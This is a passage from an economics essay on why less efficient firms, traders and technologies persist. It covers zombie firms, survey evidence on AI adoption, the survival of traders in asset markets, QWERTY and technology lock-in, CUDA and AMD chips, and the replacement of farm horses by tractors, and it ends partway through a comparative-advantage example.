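Lenient credit can do more, because it replaces the profits that a weak firm fails to earn. Hsieh and Klenow describe two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. As a result, the connected firm keeps adding capital that earns little, and the other cannot afford capital that would earn a lot. In China, state-owned plants earned 41% less revenue per unit of input than private domestic plants, as if they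 were being subsidized to keep operating. Economists call firms that survive only because lenders support them "zombie firms".

Private investors can have the same effect without any political motive. In some of Blume and Easley's 2002 examples, investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and keep funding badly run firms indefinitely.

Sunk costs also delay the closure of less efficient firms. A company can rarely sell a specialised factory for what it paid, so it will keep the factory running as long as sales cover wages and materials, even if they never repay the original investment. A more efficient rival may then have to wait until the machines wear out to displace it.

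Regulation sometimes raises costs only for the more efficient competitor. Hsieh and Klenow cite a 1998 McKinsey study of Brazil, where labour rules made staff more expensive for supermarkets than for informal shops. The informal shops were less productive but still kept a large share of the retail trade.

None of these explanations accounts for most of the gap. Hsieh and Klenow found that a plant's ownership, age, size and region together explained less than 10% of the variation in revenue per unit of input in China and less than 5% in India. Klenow (2022) lists as a basic fact of the subject that much of this variation persists over time, so it doesn't just reflect plants having good and bad years.

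### Closures and new firms

Efficiency still matters, despite the weak link between productivity and growth. Syverson reports that, in virtually every country, period and industry economists have studied, more productive plants are more likely to survive than less efficient competitors. He also cites research attributing a substantial part of US productivity growth to business shifting towards more productive plants, including through closures and new entrants.

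New firms face especially strong selection. According to Bottazzi and colleagues, around half of them close within five years, while some of the survivors gain market share and add significantly to their industry's productivity. Dosi and colleagues could not measure closures, because their data do not distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped appearing in the records. They also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. Their result therefore concerns competition among established firms and is compatible with strong selection among new and small ones.

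Allocation can also improve quickly when protection weakens. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that better allocation raised Chinese manufacturing productivity by 2% a year between 1998 and 2005, while state ownership was declining. This was perhaps a third of all productivity growth in Chinese industry. In India, to their surprise, allocation worsened between 1987 and 1994, even though many reforms began then.

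Competition thus removes some of the worst firms but can leave a wide range of productivity among the rest for decades. The large within effect complicates this picture because firms can also drop old routines and copy better ones. An old routine can disappear this way even though the firms that started with it all survive.

### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Recent surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of the firms used it. In a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, only 18% did, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The surveys used different samples and questions, but in both, firms with other advantages were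 more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used it more, and the Census Bureau found that at least half of the very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. Anyone who simply compares users with non-users will therefore credit AI with strengths that the users already had.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, tried to avoid this problem with data on 2,600 listed US firms from 2011 to 2021. They dated each adoption by when the firm installed AI products, and compared how adopters and non-adopters changed afterwards. They attribute to AI an 8.87% rise in productivity at the adopters and a 0.7% fall at the non-adopters.

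A firm can become more productive without gaining much market share. In the study by Dosi and colleagues, a 1% rise in productivity went with about 0.2% of extra sales, and the effect did not build up in later years. If the same held for the firms Acharya and colleagues studied, an 8.87% rise in productivity would go with a one-time sales increase of just under 2%. Most of the period Acharya and colleagues studied came before today's language models, which may have larger effects. Yet when Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, more than 80% reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity.

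The National Center for the Middle Market's *AI Adoption in the Middle Market Isn't About Experimentation* reports a much larger difference, from a survey of mid-sized US companies at the end of 2025. Of the 854 companies that used AI, 87% said their revenue had grown, compared with 66% of the 151 that did not. Average revenue growth was 12.9% for users and 5.8% for non-users. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the survey did not separate the effect of AI from other differences between them. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap lasted, and companies in the two groups were of similar size, the users would need more than forty years to go from 85% of the groups' combined revenue to 99%.

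The advantage may also shrink as firms grow. *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, from the British trade research centre CITP, reports that employing people with AI skills raises a firm's sales, but less so in very large firms. Smaller firms gained mainly in their home markets and larger ones mainly abroad, so they were not always taking customers from each other.

Firms that don't use AI can also adopt it. The firms in the Census Bureau's survey expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. In the replicator equation, that is an s of about 50% a year, compared with about 6.5% a year for the revenue gap among mid-sized companies. The two surveys cover different firms, and the 50% figure is based only on an expectation. But if the true ratio is close to this, most firms without AI will adopt it long before firms with AI can displace them by growing faster. Working without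 AI could then nearly disappear, even though most of the firms that used to work that way would survive.

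## Accurate and inaccurate traders in asset markets

Among established firms, selection stalled largely because the profitable ones grew little faster than the rest. In an asset market, success leads to growth more directly. A trader whose bet pays off can bet more next time without building a factory or hiring anyone. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, quote the economist Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more weight and bring prices closer to true values. Economists have since proved him right under certain assumptions. In their models, a type is a belief or a trading rule, and its share is the fraction of all wealth that its followers hold.

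### A bet on a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, and Ben thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, they can buy tickets that pay $1 if the coin lands heads and tickets that pay $1 if it lands tails. Blume and Easley analyse a market of this kind, in which traders get the same added satisfaction each time their consumption doubles. Such traders divide their money between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so Ann puts 60% of her money on heads and Ben puts 50% of his.

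If each bets $100, they spend $110 on heads and $90 on tails. The winning side collects the whole $200, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents, which is the average of their two beliefs weighted by wealth. After heads, Ann has $109.09 and Ben $90.91, or 1.2 times as much for Ann. After tails, she has $88.89 and he has $111.11, a ratio of 0.8. Later tosses multiply the ratio of their wealth by the same two numbers, whatever the prices. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

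0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

Ann gains on Ben by about 2% a round. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, she has 7.5 times as much as he does, and a heads ticket costs almost 59 cents. But there is an 18% chance of 55 heads or fewer in 100 rounds, which would leave Ben ahead. After 500 rounds, the chance that he is ahead is only about 1%.

### Who survives when traders can bet on everything

The 2% is the relative entropy of Ben's belief, a measure of how far a belief lies from the truth. If outcome i has true probability pᵢ and a trader gives it probability qᵢ, the relative entropy is

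D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. Survival also depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor β, the weight a trader gives to consumption next round relative to consumption now. In the coin market, β is also the fraction of wealth that a trader saves each round. The two combine into a survival index:

survival index = ln β − D

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) prove that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive. More generally, each trader has a survival index that rises with patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. The proofs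 require complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome at every date, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits.

Traders with wrong beliefs ruin themselves through trades they make willingly. Ben is certain that about half the tosses will be heads in the long run. He considers a future with 60% heads practically impossible, so he sells his claims to consumption in that future and buys claims to consumption in futures with 50% heads. Ann does the reverse. When the coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ben has little left to consume because he has already sold nearly all his claims for that outcome.

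A trader with accurate beliefs can still lose by betting badly. In Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, all traders save at the same rate, and the winner is whoever maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a strategy that gamblers call the Kelly rule. Sandroni notes that if nobody follows this rule, the most accurate forecaster may not win. Suppose Cara also knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but she likes risk and puts 75% of her money on heads. She loses about 5.4% a round relative to Ann, while Ben loses only 2%, so Ben outlasts her. In the later models, traders also choose how much to save, and their attitude to risk no longer affects who survives.

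### Patience and opposite errors

Now make Ann less patient than Ben:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the coin lands heads | 60% | 50% |
| Discount factor β | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ln β | −0.051 | −0.020 |
| Relative entropy D | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.040 |

Ben now gains on Ann by about 1.1% a round. From an equal start, he has three times her wealth after 100 rounds, 60 of them heads, and in the long run he has practically all the wealth. He bets worse, but he gains on her because he saves 98% of his wealth each round and she saves only 95%. The price of a heads ticket settles at 50 cents, so selection has made the price less accurate than it was at the start.

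Prices can also become less accurate when everyone is equally patient. Suppose Ben, who believes in 50%, trades only with Dan, who believes in 68%. If they start with equal wealth, the price is the average of their beliefs, 59 cents, which is nearly right. Dan's relative entropy is 0.014 and Ben's is 0.020, so Dan eventually ends up with all the wealth and the price rises to 68 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the single most accurate trader removes any accuracy that came from opposite errors cancelling out.

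### When traders cannot bet against each other

Ann beats Ben because she can buy the tickets he underrates. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey includes an example in which no such trade is possible. Two traders can save only by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. The realist knows this, but the optimist believes it triples their money. Given their preferences, a higher expected return makes them save more, so the realist saves 25% of her wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both double what they save, so the optimist's wealth relative to the realist's grows by half each period. After nine periods, the realist's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 2.5%.

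The optimist is wrong every time, but the realist has no way to profit from his mistake. If they could also trade a security that paid out only when the money tripled, the optimist would buy it from the realist and lose what he paid. Blume and Easley admit they contrived the numbers, but the problem is common because real markets offer no way to bet on many things, such as one's own future wages.

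The theorem can also fail if an economy's total resources grow without limit. Survival then depends partly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to each trader, so a trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with everything, even in complete markets.

### Noise traders and the lucky few

Noise traders trade on mistaken or irrelevant information. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary. They take on too much risk, but can earn higher expected returns than rational investors because risky assets pay more on average. If they do not affect prices, the probability that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth can be close to one.

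Blume and Easley object that survival depends on the expected logarithm of wealth, not on the expected return. In an extreme example, a bookmaker sells heads and tails tickets at 50 cents each, and a thousand reckless traders each bet everything on heads every round, each with a separate coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Their expected return is 20% a round, compared with 4% for a trader who follows Ann's rule. After ten rounds, about six of them will still have money, but each of the six will have 1,024 times what they started with. The group will therefore have about six times its original wealth, compared with about one and a half times for a group following Ann's rule. After 20 rounds, there is a 96% chance that all the reckless traders are bankrupt.

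De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that a few lucky noise traders could keep the group's share rising even as a typical member's share fell. According to Blume and Easley, this works only with infinitely many traders, because in any finite group the lucky streaks eventually end. They also point out that the 1991 model sets prices from outside, so rational traders cannot exploit the noise traders' mistakes. Their objections are convincing about the long run, but the reckless group was well ahead after ten rounds, and anyone who judged the strategies then would have picked the wrong one.

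### How many centuries it takes

Many mistakes about shares are smaller than Ben's mistake about the coin, and they are harder to detect because returns vary so much. Suppose an investor overestimates an asset's average yearly return by two percentage points, and the yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the relative entropy is ½ × (2/16)², or about 0.008 a year. At that rate, accurate traders would need nearly 1,200 years to go from 1% of the wealth to 99%.

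Selection is also slow in more realistic models. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that if everyone has the same preferences, investors who are wrong about the economy's growth rate cannot survive in the long run, but that selection against them is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong can dominate the market.

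Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, studied investors with correct beliefs who dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In their calibrated model, these investors' share of wealth eventually falls toward zero, but after 100 years it is still, on average, more than half of what it was at the start. A 2% difference in patience is enough to reverse the outcome. Loss-averse investors lose their influence on share prices much sooner than they lose their wealth, because they stop buying shares.

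The traders in Blume and Easley's models live forever. Real investors die, and their heirs may inherit their money but not their skill. This is a form of imperfect copying, and when selection is slow, even a small amount can let inaccurate traders keep a large share of the wealth. If accurate traders' wealth grew 0.8% a year faster than inaccurate traders', but 0.4% of it passed to inaccurate heirs each year, inaccurate traders would hold half the wealth indefinitely.

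### Learning algorithms as traders

Automated trading now dominates stock exchanges, and an algorithm can go through far more rounds in a day than a person. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extended the selection theorems to two families of learning algorithms. A Bayesian algorithm starts with a list of possible models of the market and shifts its confidence towards those that predict best. A no-regret algorithm works without such a list, adjusting its investments in response to results so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret is how far its growth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

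A no-regret algorithm is not guaranteed to survive. An algorithm survives only if its total regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. If a Bayesian trader considers a finite list of models that includes the correct one, its total regret stays bounded on average, while a good no-regret algorithm's total regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If that regret equals half the logarithm, the algorithm's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to roughly a tenth after 100 rounds, a hundredth after 10,000 and a thousandth after a million. The algorithm is eventually displaced completely, even though the Bayesian's advantage per round shrinks towards zero.

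The result reverses if the Bayesian's list leaves out the correct model, however close the nearest one is. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the Bayesian's best model says 59%. The Bayesian loses about 0.02% a round forever, and the same no-regret algorithm overtakes it after roughly 25,000 rounds. That would take a century at one round per trading day, or about seven hours at one round per second if each second brought as much information as a day. Small random errors in how the Bayesian weighs new evidence would also drive it out of the market.

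In both cases, wealth goes to the algorithm whose forecasts end up closer to the truth. However, Easley and colleagues assume that no algorithm considers its own effect on prices. Their theorems therefore do not cover a market in which a few large algorithms learn to keep prices favourable to all of them and could profit by avoiding competition rather than by forecasting well.

### Markets that keep changing

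The financial economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis as a broader alternative to the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. In the Nautilus interview *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin*, he describes efficiency as a special case that arises when the environment is stable and natural selection has acted on investors for a long time. Because the environment changes, a strategy that succeeded under one set of conditions may fail under the next. Hutchinson explained the variety of plankton in much the same way, by comparing how long competitive exclusion takes with how long conditions stay the same.

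Lo's hypothesis is plausible, but to predict whether a given market is efficient, one would need to know both of those times. Other factors matter too. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the replicator equation to traders, and in its model, whether less rational types persist depends on how the types affect one another's returns and on differences in the frictions they face.

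A long stable period can also make the next adjustment slower. In the coin market, wealth moves between traders by the same formula that a Bayesian uses to update probabilities. Suppose one trader believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, another believes 40%, and the coin does land heads 60% of the time for 1,000 rounds. The first trader will then typically be about 10³⁵ times richer than the second. If the coin then switches to 40% heads, the second trader needs another 1,000 rounds to catch up. In practice, the second trader would have run out of money long before the switch.

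Easley and colleagues found the same weakness in Bayesian algorithms and corrected it by keeping the weight on every model from falling too close to zero. The modified algorithm still has bounded regret on average when nothing changes, and its regret grows only logarithmically when conditions shift. The market equivalent would be investors who keep funding a few traders whose methods seem obsolete.

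## Keyboards and other standards that early adoption locks in

A trader in the coin market gains nothing when other people adopt the same beliefs, but a typewriter, a video recorder or a programming language becomes more useful as more people choose the same kind. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Increasing returns are a form of frequency dependence that favours common types, so a technology that becomes common early may displace a better one.

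### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the logic in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published the best-known version in 1989. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. One person chooses at a time, in random order, when their old equipment wears out, and keeps what they choose. Half of the people (R-users) prefer A and half (S-users) prefer B, but each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

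Suppose these are the values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | $20, plus $2 per earlier adopter of A | $11, plus $2 per earlier adopter of B |
| S-user | $14, plus $2 per earlier adopter of A | $19, plus $2 per earlier adopter of B |

At first, R-users choose A and S-users choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. S-users prefer B by $5, so a lead of two for A, worth $4, is too small to change their choice. A lead of three is worth $6, so S-users then choose A too, and B never gains another adopter. Likewise, B wins if it ever gets five ahead, because that lead is worth $10 and R-users prefer A by only $9.

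Adoption is certain to reach one of the two thresholds eventually, after an average of 3 × 5 = 15 arrivals. A reaches its threshold first with probability 5/8. B therefore takes the whole market three times in eight, even though A is worth $2 more when averaged over both kinds of user. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the calculation to unequal numbers of R-users and S-users. If 60% of arrivals are R-users, B still wins about one time in ten.

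Intervening early is much cheaper than intervening late. When A leads by three adopters, S-users prefer it by only $1, so a $2 subsidy would keep them on B. After another hundred people adopt A, the subsidy would have to exceed $201.

With constant returns, earlier adopters don't change a technology's value to later ones, so R-users always choose A and S-users always choose B. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 arrivals, it is typically about 100, and A's share is within about a percentage point of 50%, so both technologies last. Both also last when returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. If one technology gets too far ahead, it becomes less appealing and newcomers choose the other.

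Arthur also noted that increasing returns may not exclude a technology if they level off. If the benefit from earlier adopters could never exceed $4 in the example, S-users, who prefer B by $5, would always choose B.

### Why typists use QWERTY

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1867, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners applied for a patent on a typewriter. Its typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon offered other layouts, including the "Ideal" keyboard, which had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English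 words. Some of the rival machines had no typebars and so didn't need a layout that reduced jams. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

David explained this by the arrival in the late 1880s of touch typing, which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was now of little use to an employer without a typist who knew its layout (technical interrelatedness). As more typists learned QWERTY, QWERTY machines became more useful to employers, and as employers bought more of them, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY (economies of scale). Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain (hard-to-reverse investment), so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

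Paul David concluded that the typewriter industry had settled on "the wrong system", the QWERTY keyboard. He compared it with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, he wrote, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### Was the Dvorak layout better?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. They had trouble finding a copy of the Navy study, and finally found one held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts. In that study, which they describe in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28%.

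The experimenters measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with that of the last four, which hid some of the early progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the QWERTY gain would be a little over 50%. The Dvorak group's 75% is still higher, but the report gave no information about the QWERTY typists' abilities, so the remaining difference is weak evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. According to the office-machine expert Earle Strong, Dvorak, who held the patent, also ran the experiment himself.

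Strong ran his own test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists training on QWERTY. *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the layout's supporters reply that Strong had a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the test. The most cited experiment on each side is therefore small and open to suspicion of bias.

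Other results point to a small difference. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. Even if the new layout caused all of that gain, a typist would need 4,000 hours of typing, or about two years of typing full-time, to recover the training time.

The claim that retraining typists paid for itself in ten days also fails on economic grounds. If it were true, employers with large typing pools would have had good reason to retrain their typists. David argued that employers would not pay for a skill that a typist could take to another job. That risk is a good reason to avoid an investment that takes years to pay off, but few typists would leave within ten days.

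Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, challenge the idea that QWERTY was an accident. The early machines jammed mostly when a typist used neighbouring typebars one after the other, and Sholes put letters that rarely occur together in English on neighbouring typebars. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which is about 145,000 words long, would use neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore an excellent layout for the machine Sholes was building.

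Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY's survival has little to do with its history, since computer users can now change their layout for free and hardly any do. That argument is weaker, because free software removes only the cost of converting the machine, which was already low in David's account. Typists still have to retrain, and those who learn another layout will still find QWERTY on almost every other keyboard.

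This dispute casts more doubt on David's claim that QWERTY is inferior than on the mechanism he proposed for its dominance. Liebowitz and Margolis even supply some evidence for that mechanism. To show that QWERTY faced real competition, they cite typists who won contests and set speed records in the late 1880s on the rival Caligraph machine, which had a different layout. But if several layouts were about equally fast, Arthur's model can explain why one of them took almost the whole market, while speed alone can't.

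In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three ways early choices can matter. A choice may be harmless, turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known, or be a mistake that people could have avoided or could still profitably correct. Only the last is a serious market failure, and the evidence doesn't show that QWERTY is one.

### Owners, quality and the cost of switching

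Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that an owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B becomes the better choice once there are more than thirty adopters. With no owners and no foresight, everyone chooses A. If each technology has an owner who expects 100 adopters, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B can outbid A.

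This works only if B's owner knows how good B will become and can raise the money to wait. Expectations can also help the worse system because, as David observed, a system may win just because buyers expect it to.

A large enough difference in quality can overcome an early lead without a subsidy. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The first model recorded only one hour, too short for a film. In the summer of 1977, RCA introduced a machine that used the rival VHS format and recorded four hours. A maker of Betamax machines cut its price to $996, just under RCA's $1,000, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. VHS was better on recording time, which many buyers cared about most, though people often cite it as an inferior product that won by luck.

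Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. The result counts against the idea that an early lead is enough to lock in a worse platform. But participants in such an experiment can switch platforms without spending weeks relearning a skill.

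The weeks of retraining are a switching cost, meaning the money, time and risk involved in moving from one technology to another. Habit can also act as a switching cost, as when a customer keeps using one language model without trying others. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, people have no reason to leave an old technology unless the total future gain, discounted to its present value, exceeds the switching cost. So existing users may not adopt a better technology, and a lower switching cost can lead them to switch even if neither technology improves.

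Converters, which let users of one technology work with products made for another, lower this cost. They also weaken increasing returns, because what everyone else uses matters less. Suppose a converter in the earlier example reduces the value of each earlier adopter from $2 to 40 cents. A now needs a lead of 13 to win over the S-users, and B needs a lead of 23 to win over the R-users, so lock-in takes 299 arrivals on average instead of 15. A converter introduced late has to reduce this value further. If A is already 103 ahead, S-users still prefer A by about $36 with the 40-cent converter, and they will return to B only if a converter brings the value of each earlier adopter below about 5 cents.

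### Software for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia leads the market for AI chips partly because of CUDA, its system for programming them. Programmers have built a large body of software on CUDA, and much of it will not run on other makers' chips. This case has all three of David's features: chips need compatible software, each new CUDA program makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer, and rewriting code tuned for one design takes engineers a lot of work.

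Converters for this code existed before language models could write it. *UniPar* (2025) lists several, including one from Nvidia's rival AMD that translates CUDA into HIP, AMD's own language. Many translate only from one language into one other. Language models are more flexible, but the task is hard. *ParEval-Repo* (2025) tested them on whole projects, where a model must also rewrite the files that control how the program is assembled. The translated code must also be fast, and *HPCTransCompile* (2025) described using language models to translate high-performance CUDA code as underexplored.

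*Kaizen* (July 2026) reported that the best of several specially trained models correctly translated CUDA code into OpenMP 79% of the time. OpenMP is an open standard that works on several makers' chips. At that rate, engineers still have to find and fix the failures.

More recent results are much better. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the low-level code needed to run another model on an AMD chip. The work took about three days, compared with up to 12 months before, but covered only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input. *LARK* (2026) describes a tool for checking such code, which uses the proof language Lean to reason about chip programs written by language models. Extending the tool from CUDA to HIP took about a third as many lines as the CUDA version,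 and 91% of the lines in the HIP translator were identical to those in the CUDA translator.

Suppose switching to AMD chips costs $50 million in engineers' time and saves $3,000 per chip. Switching would pay off for a company that buys 100,000 chips and saves $300 million, but not for one that buys 1,000 and saves $3 million. If the cost of switching fell in the same proportion as Anthropic's time, to about $400,000, it would pay off for the smaller buyer too. The cost would probably fall by less, because testing and the risk of failure would remain.

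The largest buyers had begun to spread their purchases before these results. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, still calls Nvidia the clear frontrunner, but reports that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to AMD chips that will draw six gigawatts of power. Anthropic runs its models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and plans to use up to a million of Google's. Nvidia's early lead in software did not keep its biggest customers from also using other chips. AMD is also acting as the kind of owner Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) describes its attempt to win customers through software, complete systems and a partnership with Anthropic.

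In July 2026, an AMD executive said that he hardly discusses Nvidia's CUDA with customers any more. He explained that most AI developers now work with higher-level tools that handle the chip's own language for them, and that AI agents have begun adapting customers' software to AMD's chips. 快科技, the Chinese technology outlet that reported his remarks in *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026), pointed out that AMD has an obvious interest in saying so. It added that data centres often cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so many buyers may prefer equipment that others have already proved reliable. Automated translation does not remove Nvidia's advantage in proven reliability, which it will keep until more companies have run large systems on other chips.

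## Horses, tractors and human workers

Typists kept QWERTY because they had already learned it, but tractors and cars displaced nearly all of American farmers' horses within forty years, even though the farmers already owned the animals and knew how to work them. Before this decline, the number of horses and mules in the US had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, put the number on farms at more than 26 million in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

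In 1910, farm horses were worth about 25% of a year's farm output and tractors 0.3%. By 1960, horses were worth 1% and tractors 13.5%. Tractors' share of the combined value rose from about 1% to 93%. In the replicator equation, this rise corresponds to an average s of about 14% a year.

### Why tractors took decades

After inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, but adoption sped up only after 1940, so price does not explain the delay. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute it partly to the lower quality of early tractors. The average quality of new tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. One improvement was rubber tyres, which let a farmer use the same tractor on widely separated fields, according to a comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

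The other reason was cheap labour. Horses took more of a farmer's time than tractors did. Suppose a team of horses costs $100 a year and takes 400 hours of work, while a tractor that does the same job costs $300 and takes 100 hours. At a wage of 50 cents an hour, the horses cost $300 in total and the tractor $350. At $1 an hour, the horses cost $500 and the tractor $400. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, so for a long time many farmers had good reason to keep their horses.

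Manuelli and Seshadri tested both explanations in a model of farming. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, it produced far too few in every decade. Other economists have blamed farmers or their lenders for the delay. Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one. Manuelli and Seshadri's model reproduces the spread of tractors without assuming any such mistakes, though after 1940 horses disappear faster in the model than they did in reality.

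In the model, cheaper horses would hardly have changed tractor adoption, because the price of the animal was a small part of what a farmer spent on using it. Even a free horse needs feed, veterinary care and a driver. Once those costs exceed the cost of a tractor, cutting the horse's price cannot keep it in use.

Tractors also displaced farm workers, whose number in the US fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960. But many people who left farms could take jobs in cities, and the wages of those who stayed rose. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) estimates that farm mechanisation raised US GDP by more than 8%, a gain that people shared in but horses did not.

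### Leontief's comparison

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but in a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that computers were taking over mental work, starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones.

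Leontief also warned against taking comfort from productivity statistics. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he showed how odd output per worker is as a measure by calculating the same ratio for horses and tractors. If the harvest had stayed constant from 1920 to 1960, the harvest per horse would still have risen almost ninefold, because so few horses were left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that workers are becoming harder to replace.

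At first, events seemed to support Leontief's forecast. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 after appearing to ratchet upwards from one business cycle to the next. Then the trend stopped. Two centuries of automation have not left most people without work, which is real evidence against his forecast. But horse numbers also grew through sixty years of railway building, because railways could do only part of what horses did. The record of past machines is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a machine that can do everything a worker does.

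### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer Leontief with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Someone who is worse at every task can still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or handle 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or handle two calls. Each call the AI takes means two fewer contracts, while each call a person takes means only half a contract fewer. A company has 100 hours of AI time and 100 hours of staff time, and must handle 200 calls. If the AI takes the calls, it spends 20 hours on them and drafts 1,600 contracts in the other 80, while the staff draft 100, for a total of 1,700. If the staff take the calls, the AI can draft 2,000 contracts, which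 is 300 more.

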